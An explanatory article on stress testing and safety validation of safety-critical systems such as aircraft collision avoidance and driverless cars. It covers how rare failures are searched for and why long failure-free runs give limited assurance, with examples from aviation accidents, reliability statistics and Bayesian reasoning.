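# Stress testing of safety-critical systems: why rare failures are hard to find and how analysing them informs estimates of risk

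## What counts as a failure, and what stress testing looks for

Stress testing means searching, usually in simulation, for circumstances in which a safety-critical system fails. A system is safety-critical when its failures can kill people or destroy property. Examples include aircraft collision avoidance systems, driverless trucks and some AI agents with permission to act on real computer systems. Engineers use the failures they find to repair the system and to judge how much risk remains. Stress testing is also called safety validation, and the JuliaCon talk *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025) treats the two names as synonyms. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) sets out the vocabulary for software and machinery that interact over time.

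### How a collision avoidance system works

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024). When two airliners approach each other, each system sends out a radio query and the other aircraft's transponder replies. The system calculates range and bearing from the reply and uses the altitude that the other aircraft reports. If the two come too close, the crew hears a traffic advisory, a warning to look out. If the danger grows, the crew receives a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or keep the vertical speed within limits, but never to turn. The pilot then flies the manoeuvre.

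TCAS II, the older of the two systems now in service, issues a resolution advisory between 15 and 35 seconds before the projected moment of closest approach, with longer warnings at higher altitudes. ACAS Xa, the member of the newer ACAS X family intended to replace TCAS II, gives crews the same advisories but bases them on a probability distribution over the other aircraft's position and velocity. It also allows for uncertainty about what the other pilot will do, and combines a table of costs computed in advance with calculations on board. European rules published on EUR-Lex require either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa on aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or are authorised to carry more than 19 passengers.

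The systems coordinate because having both aircraft climb would not separate them. The first system to declare a threat chooses a direction and transmits it, and the other takes the complementary direction. Occasionally, both declare a threat at the same instant and choose incompatible directions. If so, the aircraft with the higher transponder address switches. Either system can later strengthen or reverse its advisory, for instance because a pilot reacted late or the other aircraft manoeuvred unexpectedly.

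### From an encounter to a failure

To test such a system, an engineer has to decide what counts as part of it. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for dangerous encounters involving prototypes of ACAS X. Their *system under test* was the collision avoidance software alone. Everything else was its *environment*: the aircraft, the sensors and, perhaps less obviously, the pilots. They modelled the pilots as obeying each first advisory after five seconds and each later change after three.

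The *simulator* is the program that runs the system and environment together, in this case one second at a time. At each step the system receives measurements and may issue an advisory, and the pilots and aircraft respond. A *disturbance* is anything random that can affect the outcome, such as a gust of wind, an error in a measured altitude, or a pilot's decision to begin a turn. The *disturbance model*, written $p(x)$, gives the probability of each disturbance, or sequence of disturbances, in real operation. Experts can write this model from what they know or fit it to data. For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues used a model that others had fitted to radar recordings of US airspace. They kept the sensors free of error, so only the pilots' own intended manoeuvres varied at random.

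A *trajectory* is the record of every state, action and disturbance in one run. Once the engineer has fixed the system, the environment and the starting positions, the disturbances alone determine what happens. Corso and colleagues therefore write a run as $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the sequence of disturbances and $\mathbf{s}$ is the resulting sequence of states.

None of this yields a failure until somebody has written down what must not happen. For collision avoidance the usual *safety requirement* is that no near mid-air collision, or NMAC, occurs. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation, defines an NMAC as two aircraft simultaneously coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. (Americans sometimes use the term more loosely, according to SKYbrary's *NMAC* (2022), for close calls in general.) "Simultaneously"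 matters here. One aircraft can pass directly over another with 1,000 feet between them, at a horizontal distance of zero, without any NMAC. As a formula the requirement is

$$\Box\,\neg\,(d_h < 500 \;\wedge\; d_v < 100)$$

where $d_h$ and $d_v$ are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet, $\wedge$ means "and", $\neg$ means "not", and the box means "at every moment of the run". The notation comes from temporal logic, a language for statements about how things change over time. Engineers often prefer it to ordinary prose because it is less ambiguous and a computer can check it against any trajectory. A *failure* is a trajectory that violates the requirement.

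The choice of requirement determines which runs count as failures. If two aircraft pass 400 feet apart at the same altitude, the run is a failure even if both land undamaged. This formula covers only NMACs. A system that sent aircraft climbing and diving at the first sign of traffic might satisfy it and still be useless in service, so designers need to track needless advisories separately.

### Why "can it fail?" is often the wrong question

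An NMAC happens between two aircraft, not within a single system. Corso and colleagues conclude more generally that testing has to cover the system and its environment together. Version 7.0 of TCAS II, for example, would not reverse an advisory while two aircraft converging in altitude stayed within 100 feet of each other. This flaw became dangerous when one pilot did not respond to an advisory, or when the other aircraft had no TCAS and its pilot was following a controller's instruction. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014) lists the flaw as a contributory factor in the accident at Yaizu, Japan, in 2001 and the mid-air collision at Überlingen, Germany, in 2002.

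That failure could be attributed to the software or to the crews' conduct, and the remedies addressed both. ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter from the UN's aviation agency, urged states to make sure that pilots never manoeuvre against a resolution advisory, even if a controller tells them to. Version 7.1 of the software later improved the reversal logic.

When the test includes the environment, however, failure is fairly easy to produce. Suppose two aircraft are flying level, 500 feet apart in altitude, and are about to pass. The pilot of the upper one suddenly dives at 4,000 feet per minute, ignores every advisory, and covers the 500 feet in seven and a half seconds. The lower aircraft's system issues an advisory the instant the dive begins. If its pilot responds as Lee and colleagues assumed, with a five-second delay and then an acceleration of a quarter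 of $g$, the lower aircraft has moved only about 25 feet when the upper one reaches it. With the right timing, the result is an NMAC that no advisory issued after the start of the dive could have prevented.

Lee and colleagues' search found similar encounters, which they compare to an oncoming car swerving into one's lane at the last moment. The system could intervene before any dive begins, but then it would also interrupt a great many harmless flights. Lee and colleagues say nobody can completely eliminate the risk of an NMAC, for reasons that include the need for an acceptable alert rate, surveillance errors and the pilot's reaction time.

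We already know that a system like this can fail, so an engineer learns more by asking which failures are likely and how likely failure is overall. Asking whether a system can fail is still useful when disturbances have firm limits, for example when a sensor's error can never exceed a known bound, because the answer might be no.

### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks, writing $\psi$ for the requirement and $f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$ for a run that violates it. *Falsification* is the search for any failure at all:

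$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \text{ such that } f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$$

*Most likely failure analysis* is the search for the failing trajectory with the highest probability under the disturbance model:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{subject to } f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$$

*Failure probability estimation* concerns the chance that a run drawn from the disturbance model ends in failure:

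$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not, so its average over many runs is the share of runs that fail.

Completing one of these tasks can leave much of the others undone. An imaginary simulator that can produce only five trajectories illustrates this.

| Trajectory | What happens | Probability | Horizontal and vertical separation at the closest point (feet) | NMAC? |
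|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both pilots follow their advisories promptly | 0.900 | 200 and 650 | No |
| B | One pilot reacts late | 0.090 | 300 and 140 | No |
| C | The aircraft cross in altitude just before the pilots react | 0.005 | 350 and 60 | Yes |
| D | One pilot obeys a controller and flies against the advisory | 0.004 | 150 and 40 | Yes |
| E | One pilot dives without warning | 0.001 | 100 and 10 | Yes |

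For falsification, C, D and E are equally good answers. The most likely failure is C. The failure probability is 0.005 + 0.004 + 0.001, or 0.01. If engineers change the system so that C ends safely and nothing else changes, the failure probability falls by half, to 0.005.

Dropping A and B from the table and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one gives C a probability of 0.5, D 0.4 and E 0.1. This is the *failure distribution*, which describes how the system fails when it does fail. In a realistic simulator, it spreads over infinitely many trajectories, and $p(\mathbf{x})$ is a probability density, which can rank trajectories by likelihood but is not the probability of any one of them. The single most likely failure may account for only a small part of the total probability of failure, while a broad group of individually less likely failures accounts for most of it.

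The table also helps explain *miss distance*, a measure of how close a run without failure came to failing. Searches rely heavily on it, because without it they can't distinguish a near-failure from any other safe run. Lee and colleagues used the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point, which is a sensible guide but does not quite match the requirement. The aircraft come closer in trajectory B (331 feet) than in trajectory C (355 feet), yet only C is an NMAC.

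The formula itself gives a better-matched number. It is the smallest value that the larger of $d_h - 500$ and $d_v - 100$ reaches during the run. This number is below zero exactly when an NMAC has occurred, and it is 40 for B and −40 for C. Corso and colleagues call this kind of measure robustness, and they warn that variables with large values can dominate it, which is a concern when horizontal distances run to miles and vertical ones to hundreds of feet. A search that only minimises robustness would also return E, at −90, the rarest failure in the table. Lee and colleagues' method, adaptive stress testing, searches for the most likely failure instead.

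### Other ways of examining a system

In formal verification, an engineer builds a mathematical model of the system and then proves, or checks exhaustively, that the requirement holds for everything the model can do. A successful proof rules out failure, which simulation generally cannot do, but it applies only to the model. The number of possible states also grows so fast that, as Lee and colleagues observe, practitioners often simplify the model or treat only part of the system. An automated prover can also stop without finding a proof, which leaves open whether the requirement holds.

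Routine testing requires far fewer resources. Experts write scenarios they think are important, or vary two or three parameters over a range, and observe how the system responds. This testing is indispensable and finds many faults, but mostly ones somebody thought to look for.

Component reliability testing measures how long a part such as a pump or a radio lasts before it wears out. It would not have revealed the flaw in TCAS version 7.0, because a unit in perfect working order would still have withheld the reversal. The problem was how the rule that withheld it combined with what pilots actually did.

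Most stress testing treats the system as a *black box*. The tester supplies inputs and observes outputs without using any knowledge of how the system works inside. White-box methods, such as formal verification, do use this knowledge. Sometimes the tester has no access to it. The FAA gave Lee and colleagues the ACAS X prototypes as compiled software whose internal state they could not see. In other cases engineers can see all the code and parameters but still cannot work out from them how the system will behave. Researchers have proved properties of small neural networks by analysing their weights, but Corso and colleagues judge that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for such techniques. The Stanford AI Lab adds that a company may want its product tested without revealing how it works.

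A black-box search that finds a failure shows that the failure can happen in the simulator, because anyone can replay the same disturbances and reproduce it. A search that finds nothing is much less conclusive. Lee and colleagues ran their search on pairs of aircraft from 100 starting positions and found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) from 18 of them. For the other 82, they could not tell whether no NMAC was possible or their search had missed one.

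## Why rare failures are hard to find

If Lee and colleagues did miss failures in those 82 encounters, several obstacles could have hidden them. The aircraft and their surroundings can be in an enormous number of states, and the number of possible futures multiplies with every second. In a mature system, failures make up a tiny share of those futures, often because several ordinary events have to coincide. The simulator's internal state may be inaccessible, and the result of a safe run may not show how close it came to failure. The survey by Corso and colleagues lists several of these obstacles together. Large safety-critical systems tend to have most of them, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

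### States and futures

In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated a driverless car turning left into traffic. They described each vehicle by its position, speed, lane and turn signal. With position and speed rounded to 15 values each, a vehicle has 15 × 15 × 2 × 2 = 900 possible states. Two vehicles have 900², or 810,000, joint states. Five vehicles have about 6 × 10¹⁴, not counting weather, pedestrians or sensor errors.

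The number of possible futures is an even greater obstacle to finding rare failures. Every 0.18 seconds, another driver in this simulation can continue as normal, brake moderately or hard, accelerate moderately or hard, flick the turn signal, or change plans about turning. With these seven options, a single driver has 7⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁴², possible sequences over 50 steps, which last nine seconds. With ten options per step, there would be 10⁵⁰ sequences, and a computer that checked a billion billion per second would need about 200 trillion times the age of the universe to check them all.

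Oddly enough, this growth with time is the easier of the two to remove. If what happens next depends only on the present state (the *Markov property*), it does not matter how the vehicles got there. An engineer then needs just one number per state, the chance $v(s)$ that a run from state $s$ ends in failure:

$$v(s) = \sum_x p(x \mid s)\, v(s')$$

Here $s'$ is the state that disturbance $x$ leads to. The value is 1 for a failure and 0 for a run that has ended safely. The computer works backwards from the collisions, a technique called *dynamic programming*. For two vehicles, one pass over the table takes fewer than six million multiplications, however many trajectories run through those states. A longer horizon adds passes instead of multiplying the work.

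However, the table needs an entry for every state, which is impractical for five vehicles. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer therefore split the scene into four pairs, each with the driverless car and one other vehicle, which leaves about 3.2 million states. They then trained a small neural network on runs of the full scene to combine the four results. Their method found more failures than the methods they compared it with, in both a two-vehicle and a five-vehicle scene.

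Splitting a scene into smaller tests can hide failures that need three participants. Lee and colleagues simulated three aircraft at once and found near mid-air collisions that no test with two aircraft could have produced. Each aircraft received conflicting coordination messages from the other two. All three systems then advised the same climb rate, so the aircraft closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation.

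A system can have too many states and possible futures to check them all. Monte Carlo testing, which draws scenarios at random, can still find failures, because the chance that a run fails depends on the share of futures that end in failure, not on the total number. If one future in ten ends in failure, ten random runs will produce one failure on average, whether there are a thousand possible futures or 10⁵⁰.

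### Rarity and lack of guidance

Suppose a run has 50 steps with ten equally likely disturbances at each, and the system fails only if one particular disturbance, say a gust from the left, occurs seven steps running. The chance that a random run contains such a streak is approximately

$$p \approx 10^{-7} + 43 \times 0.9 \times 10^{-7} \approx 4 \times 10^{-6}$$

The first term covers a streak that begins at the first step. The second covers the 43 later starting points, where some other disturbance has to come just before the streak. So about 4 in a million random runs fail, and finding one failure takes about 250,000 runs on average, even though about 4 × 10⁴⁴ different trajectories fail.

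Now suppose the engineer can see after each step whether it was correct. The engineer guesses at the first step until finding the right disturbance, which takes ten trials on average, then replays that step and starts guessing at the second. Even without knowing that all seven steps need the same gust, the engineer reaches a failure in roughly 70 trials. The failure is as rare as before, but the search is shorter because the engineer can see partial success.

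| Correct steps needed in a row | Random runs per failure, on average | Trials if each correct step is visible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 30 |
| 5 | 2,400 | 50 |
| 7 | 250,000 | 70 |
| 9 | 26 million | 90 |

Guidance is not worth using for a failure that needs three correct steps. With more steps, the gap between random and guided search grows quickly, because each further step multiplies the number of trials a random search needs by about ten but adds only ten trials to a guided one.

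Engineers can make rare failures easier to find by making the dangerous disturbance more common in the simulator. If the simulator produced the left-hand gust half the time, about one run in six would fail, and the engineer would not need step-by-step feedback. But the engineer would have to know, or learn, which disturbance to favour, and would have to correct for the change before estimating how often the real system fails. Another option is to start with a system that fails more often. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer mention work by Uesato and colleagues, who used earlier versions of a learned agent to help find failures in the final version. Presumably this works only to the extent that the versions share weaknesses.

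Guided search finds failures but does not measure how common they are. The 70 trials end with one failing trajectory but do not reveal the failure rate of 4 in a million.

A badly chosen measure of miss distance can mislead a search that relies on it. In one of Lee and colleagues' encounters, an aircraft turned away from the other before turning back towards it at eight seconds. A score that penalised every second of growing distance would have discouraged the first turn. Lee and colleagues instead scored each run only on its closest approach.

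*Driving Beyond Privilege* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes a similar hazard in training driverless cars. A simulator contains exact information, such as lane geometry and time to collision, that can be used to score the driver at every moment. Training on this score is faster and more stable, but the resulting drivers often do poorly on what matters, such as overtaking without a crash. Khanzada and Kwon therefore trained a teacher on the detailed score, and then a student that used what the teacher had learned about how traffic moves but optimised only the final outcomes. On unfamiliar lane-following routes, the student's success rate was about 23% higher than the teacher's. The paper is about learning to drive, but a stress test could go wrong in the same way, by becoming very good at producing near misses that never turn into failures.

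### When ordinary events coincide

Lee and colleagues could rarely attribute a near mid-air collision to a single cause. In one encounter, two aircraft crossed in altitude after one pilot was advised to climb but before that pilot began to respond, so the pilot started climbing from below the other aircraft. The aircraft were also turning towards each other, which left less time. Two vertical manoeuvres that the same pilot had made before receiving any advisory also contributed. The system later reversed its advisory, but this did not help because of the pilot's response delay.

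A failure can be rare because it requires a single very extreme event, such as a violent dive, or because it requires several conditions to coincide. If four independent conditions each hold in one encounter in a hundred, all four hold in one in a hundred million. The conditions may coincide much more often if they share a cause, such as a storm that both throws an aircraft about and distracts its crew.

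If a failure occurs only when four conditions are combined, an engineer who varies one condition at a time will see the system pass every test. Testing combinations can reveal the failure, but it can require far more tests. Twenty possible conditions give 4,845 sets of four, which a computer can easily test. But if each condition can begin at any of 50 steps, every set has 6.25 million possible timings. Knowing which conditions interact would reduce the number of tests needed, and so would a score that improves when two or three of the four are in place.

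### Hidden state

The dynamic programming described above does not work for the ACAS X prototypes because their internal state is hidden, and filling in a table of states requires knowing which state the system is in. The hidden state also makes it awkward to go back to a moment that seemed likely to lead to a failure and try a different continuation.

The direct remedy is a simulator that can display, save and restore its complete state. Lee and colleagues worked without one by controlling the simulator's random numbers. Simulators get these numbers from a pseudorandom number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same *seed*. By recording the seed used at each step, they could replay the first 20 seconds of a run exactly and then try something different in the next second.

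This lets the search return to a state but not recognise one it has already reached. Two different lists of seeds might lead to the same state, and the search would explore it twice. Neighbouring seeds also produce unrelated disturbances, so a search over seeds cannot try a slightly stronger version of the same gust.

### Rare in a test, common in use

Four failures per million runs sounds reassuring until the system goes into service. If it runs a million times a day, it will fail about four times daily. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ independent runs is

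$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 4 in a million, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 0.4% in 1,000 runs, 63% in 250,000 and 98% in a million. An engineer who tries the system a thousand times will almost certainly see nothing wrong, even though its users will see a failure on most days. A thousand runs without a failure are therefore weak evidence for any strong safety claim.

The formula assumes that runs fail independently. If strong crosswinds make every run riskier on some days, failures can still average four a day, but more days will have none and a few will have dozens.

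### The "curse of rarity"

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argued that the rarity of dangerous events creates a distinct problem for machine learning in driverless cars. They compared it with the older *curse of dimensionality*. In the older curse, mapping a function of $d$ variables to within an error $\epsilon$, knowing only that it cannot change too abruptly, takes on the order of $(1/\epsilon)^d$ evaluations. With 50 variables and an error of 0.1, that is about 10⁵⁰. In the curse of rarity, almost none of the data concerns danger, even when data is plentiful.

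Liu and Feng's most useful observation may be that the curse of rarity and the curse of dimensionality each hinder the usual remedy for the other. Importance sampling makes rare events common in tests, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables. They say this is why most such tests of driverless cars cover short scenes with few other road users. Deep learning works well with many variables but poorly with rare events.

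The reason lies in how a neural network learns. At each training step, a computer averages over a batch of examples to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples that are safety-critical, and suppose the contributions of all the others average out to zero. The computer could then average over everything, or count only the critical examples and enter zero for the rest. Both estimates are right on average, but their variances differ:

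$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\sigma^2_{\text{critical}}$$

If one example in a million is critical, using all the data gives at least a million times the variance of using only the critical examples. The result also assumes that an example's squared gradient is unrelated to whether the example is critical. Liu and Feng think this is roughly true early in training, when the network's parameters are still random.

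Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), a later version for the journal *Nature Communications*, describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity. They define rarity as the number of powers of ten in $1/\rho$, so the variance grows only in proportion to $1/\rho$. They add that the problem gets worse as cars become safer, because there are fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

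The theorem shows that ordinary data can drown out the signal, but it doesn't show where to find critical data. If one example in a million is critical, only about one in a thousand random batches of a thousand examples will contain a critical one, and the filtered estimate will be zero in nearly all the others. Liu and Feng acknowledge that someone still has to gather or generate the rare events.

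It is also not obvious which events to keep. The 2022 version says that crashes alone may not be enough to train a car, which also needs near misses in which it avoided a crash. It also says that much of a crash recording may be uninformative, because nothing dangerous happens until near the end.

### Training on critical moments

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023, Feng, Liu and colleagues trained the virtual vehicles around the car under test to create dangerous situations for it. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle research centre, the researchers filtered out the long stretches of driving in which everybody behaves as expected and kept moments that demand a response, such as another driver running a red light.

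*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error from rewards, and the reward here was a crash. A follow-up paper, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), describes a similar procedure. A state counts as critical if its estimated value, in terms of future crashes, is above zero. Training starts in critical states, which avoids waiting for traffic to reach one. The method then deletes the uncritical states from the record, joins up those that remain, and passes credit for a crash backwards along the shortened chain. If only 50 steps of a 6,000-step drive are critical, credit passes back through only those 50.

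University of Michigan Engineering (2023) reported that the trained traffic made testing thousands of times faster on test tracks imitating highways and city streets. Feng and colleagues gave a range of 1,000 to 100,000 times. The baseline is waiting for dangerous events to arise in natural traffic, so part of the gain reflects how slow that is. The method also depends on labelling moments correctly. In the encounter where the pilot climbed from below, a filter that kept only what followed the first advisory would have discarded two of the manoeuvres that led to the near collision.

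Later work has also concentrated on critical moments. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator that makes dangerous events more frequent and can produce several unlikely ones in sequence during continuous driving. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), one learning agent looks only for ways to cause safety-critical failures, while the driving agent trains against it to drive both safely and efficiently.

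In the most direct follow-up, University of Michigan Engineering (2026) reported in July that training on near misses as well as crashes had improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% in tests at Mcity. This fits the 2022 warning that crashes alone might not be enough. The 2023 result, by contrast, made testing faster without changing the car.

### Would more computing power be enough?

Random tests are easy to run in parallel, so for moderately rare failures, faster and more numerous computers can make more ingenious search methods unnecessary. At one run per second, the seven-step failure takes one computer about three days to find on average, and a thousand computers about four minutes. Large simulation studies can also measure how often collision avoidance fails. Lee and colleagues cite one with nearly six million encounters, which estimated that ACAS Xa had one near mid-air collision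 per 5,700 encounters.

Their own comparison is less favourable to random testing. They gave a guided search and Monte Carlo testing equal computing time on 100 encounters. The guided search found more near mid-air collisions as the time increased, while Monte Carlo testing found none. However, they ran both on a single laptop, so the result does not show how random testing would have performed on a large cluster.

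The seven-step example gives a better reason for doubt. With a thousand times more computing power, random testing can find failures that need three more correct steps. Guided search would need about thirty more trials to find the same failures. Improvements to the system also reduce the benefit of extra computing power, because finding a failure takes ten times as many runs if failures become ten times rarer.

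Faster processors do not speed up physical testing. Liu and Feng put the average distance between fatal crashes for human drivers at about 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 30 miles per hour would together take nearly four years to cover that distance once.

Running more simulations cannot reveal an event that the simulator leaves out. Lee and colleagues' simulated sensors made no errors, so a collision that depended on a misread altitude had zero probability in their simulations.

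## What a long run without failure can show

Each test that a system passes lowers the highest failure rate it could plausibly have, but this limit falls slowly. Engineers who build flight controls may need to show fewer than one failure in a billion hours. Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing alone cannot show this. Their argument has five steps:

1. Some systems must fail extremely rarely, because a single failure may kill many people.
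2. Testing on its own produces only a count of failures, and the best possible count is zero.
3. If $n$ tests produce no failures, the failure probability could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$.
4. When the required probability is very small, nobody can run enough tests before the system enters service.
5. Methods that promise the same assurance from fewer tests depend on assumptions, and checking those assumptions by experiment would take at least as much testing as the methods save.

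Critics mostly accept the arithmetic, but ask whether other kinds of evidence can make up the difference and whether the target has to be so strict.

### The rule of three

If each test fails independently with probability $p$, all $n$ tests pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. If the failure probability were above $3/n$, a clean run of $n$ tests would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore say that $n$ clean tests support a failure probability below $3/n$ at 95% confidence, and call this the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

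The same rule applies to hours of continuous operation. To support a rate below one failure per 10⁹ hours, a system must run for 3 billion hours without failing, which is about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need 342 years. If one copy failed, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

The rule also has conditions. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) consider them hard to meet. The testers must detect every failure, and the inputs in future use must follow exactly the same distribution as the inputs in the test. To show why a similar distribution is not enough, they describe software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. That combination never appears in the operating records. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will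 occasionally stop doing its job, however many hours it ran without failure before.

Ladkin and Littlewood also describe a client with 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system. By the rule of three, that is more than enough to support a failure rate below one in 10 million hours. But everything the operating system receives between starting up and shutting down counts as one input, and no such sequence is likely to occur twice. They do not see how anyone could show that future sequences will follow the same distribution as past ones.

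### Repairing bugs and voting between versions

In the first of the 1993 papers, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies until one failed would take 114 years. They added that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. They then examined two ways to reduce the amount of testing needed.

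One was a *reliability growth model*. The failure rate falls as programmers find and remove bugs, and the model extends this trend to predict the rate after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

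The choice of model makes little difference to this problem. For a trend to reach a very low failure rate, testing must find bugs that cause failures almost as rarely as the target rate, which takes almost as long as testing for the target directly. Faster testing helps only somewhat. Even at a thousand times normal speed, finding the last bug in a slow system with one input a minute would take 19 to 66 years.

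The other method was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. The system then fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. Writing $E_i$ for a failure of version $i$, the probability is

$$P_{\text{sys}} = P(E_1 \wedge E_2) + P(E_1 \wedge E_3) + P(E_2 \wedge E_3) - 2P(E_1 \wedge E_2 \wedge E_3)$$

If each version fails on one input in a million, and the versions fail independently, each pair fails together on one input in a trillion. At one input a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Testers can measure a rate of one in a million, so a feasible test appears to support a very strong claim about the system.

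If the same three versions do not fail independently, Butler and Finelli calculate that the versions could have a failure probability anywhere between zero and about 1 in 100 per hour. Separate teams can make the same mistake, for example by misreading the same sentence of the specification. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

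That experiment could refute independence because the programs failed fairly often, on about 7 inputs in 10,000. An experiment cannot confirm independence in an extremely reliable system, because joint failures may be too rare to observe even if they are much more common than independence predicts. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours, and two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Someone who then assumed independence would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 in 10 billion hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

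Repairing bugs and adding versions may still make a system safer. Butler and Finelli expected designers to keep using multiple versions, but they objected to the numbers people calculated from them.

### Predicting the next period

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem through Bayesian inference. A Bayesian begins with a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, the *prior*, and uses the test results to update it. Suppose the prior treats all failure rates $\lambda$ as equally likely, to represent ignorance. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the updated density is $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The chance of surviving another $t$ hours is then

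$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

This probability is one half when the next period is as long as the one just completed. A system that has run for a year without failing has a 91% chance of surviving the next five weeks or so (a tenth of the period already observed), a 50% chance of surviving another year, and a 9% chance of surviving ten more years.

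The even chance depends partly on how one represents ignorance of the failure rate. Another common way of doing so, which gives more weight to low rates, raises the chance to 71%. Neither figure is close to what a regulator would want for an airliner, whose fleet will fly far more hours than any test programme.

### Evidence from before the tests

Before engineers test a flight control system, they have followed a strict process, reviewed the code and perhaps built similar systems that worked well. The prior could reflect all of this evidence rather than ignorance.

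A simple family of priors has the same effect as $b$ hours of failure-free testing already completed. After $t_0$ further hours without failure, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below $3/(b+t_0)$. If the test lasts 10,000 hours and the target is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the prior must be equivalent to 2,999,990,000 hours of failure-free testing, and the test contributes only about 1/300,000 of the total. Littlewood and Strigini argue, in essence, that anyone who is confident of such a rate after a feasible test was already confident before it.

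Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, doubt that knowledge of the development process can justify that much prior confidence. An assessor may know that a process usually leaves few defects, but not how often those defects cause failures, which can vary widely between products of the same process. Prior evidence can reasonably shorten a test by some factor, but it is difficult to see what evidence would justify a factor of 300,000.

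### Software with no faults at all

Bertolino and Strigini make a more interesting suggestion, which is to ask how likely it is that the software contains no faults. A program without faults never fails, however long it runs. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the program is fault-free, and $q$ its failure probability per use if it is not. The chance of surviving $T$ uses is

$$P_{\text{surv}}(T) = \pi + (1-\pi)(1-q)^T \;\geq\; \pi$$

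The second term shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, but the first does not. For long lifetimes, a moderate $\pi$ is worth more than a very low failure rate. Bertolino and Strigini's examples assume that the program does have faults:

| System | Uses in its lifetime | Chance of no failure if $q$ is 10⁻³ | If $q$ is 10⁻⁷ | If $q$ is 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection system of one nuclear plant | 60 | 94% | 99.9994% | almost 100% |
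| Flight-critical system, 400 airliners | 3.6 million | about 0 | 70% | 99.6% |
| Critical system, one million cars | 3 billion | about 0 | about 0 | 5% |

For the airliner to have less than a 10% chance of any failure, its failure probability must be at most about 3 in 100 million per flight. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take about 100 million flights without a failure. Being 90% sure that the software has no dangerous fault would give the same assurance.

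Bertolino and Strigini think the 90% figure is plausible for very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, and for specific kinds of failure that a formal proof excludes. In other cases they would want a track record. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 29 comparable programs, all fault-free, would support the figure at 95% confidence. But few companies have written that many, and nobody can be certain that a program without known faults has none. Bertolino and Strigini also say that appropriate statistics are not being collected.

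They also warn against giving up testing. A 99% probability that a program is fault-free doesn't show how likely it is to fail if it does have a fault. The Space Shuttle's software was first delivered with a bug that had more than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a synchronisation error at start-up. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have exposed it.

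This approach suits software better than it suits a system together with its environment. Even faultless collision avoidance software cannot prevent every near mid-air collision, so for that requirement $\pi$ is zero.

### Assuming the worst about everything else

A full Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, and few engineers could defend every detail of one. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, engineers specify only the part they can defend, and the calculation uses whatever values for the rest make the prediction as pessimistic as possible. Ladkin and Littlewood mention work that reaches such conservative predictions by combining operating history with evidence that the system is free of faults.

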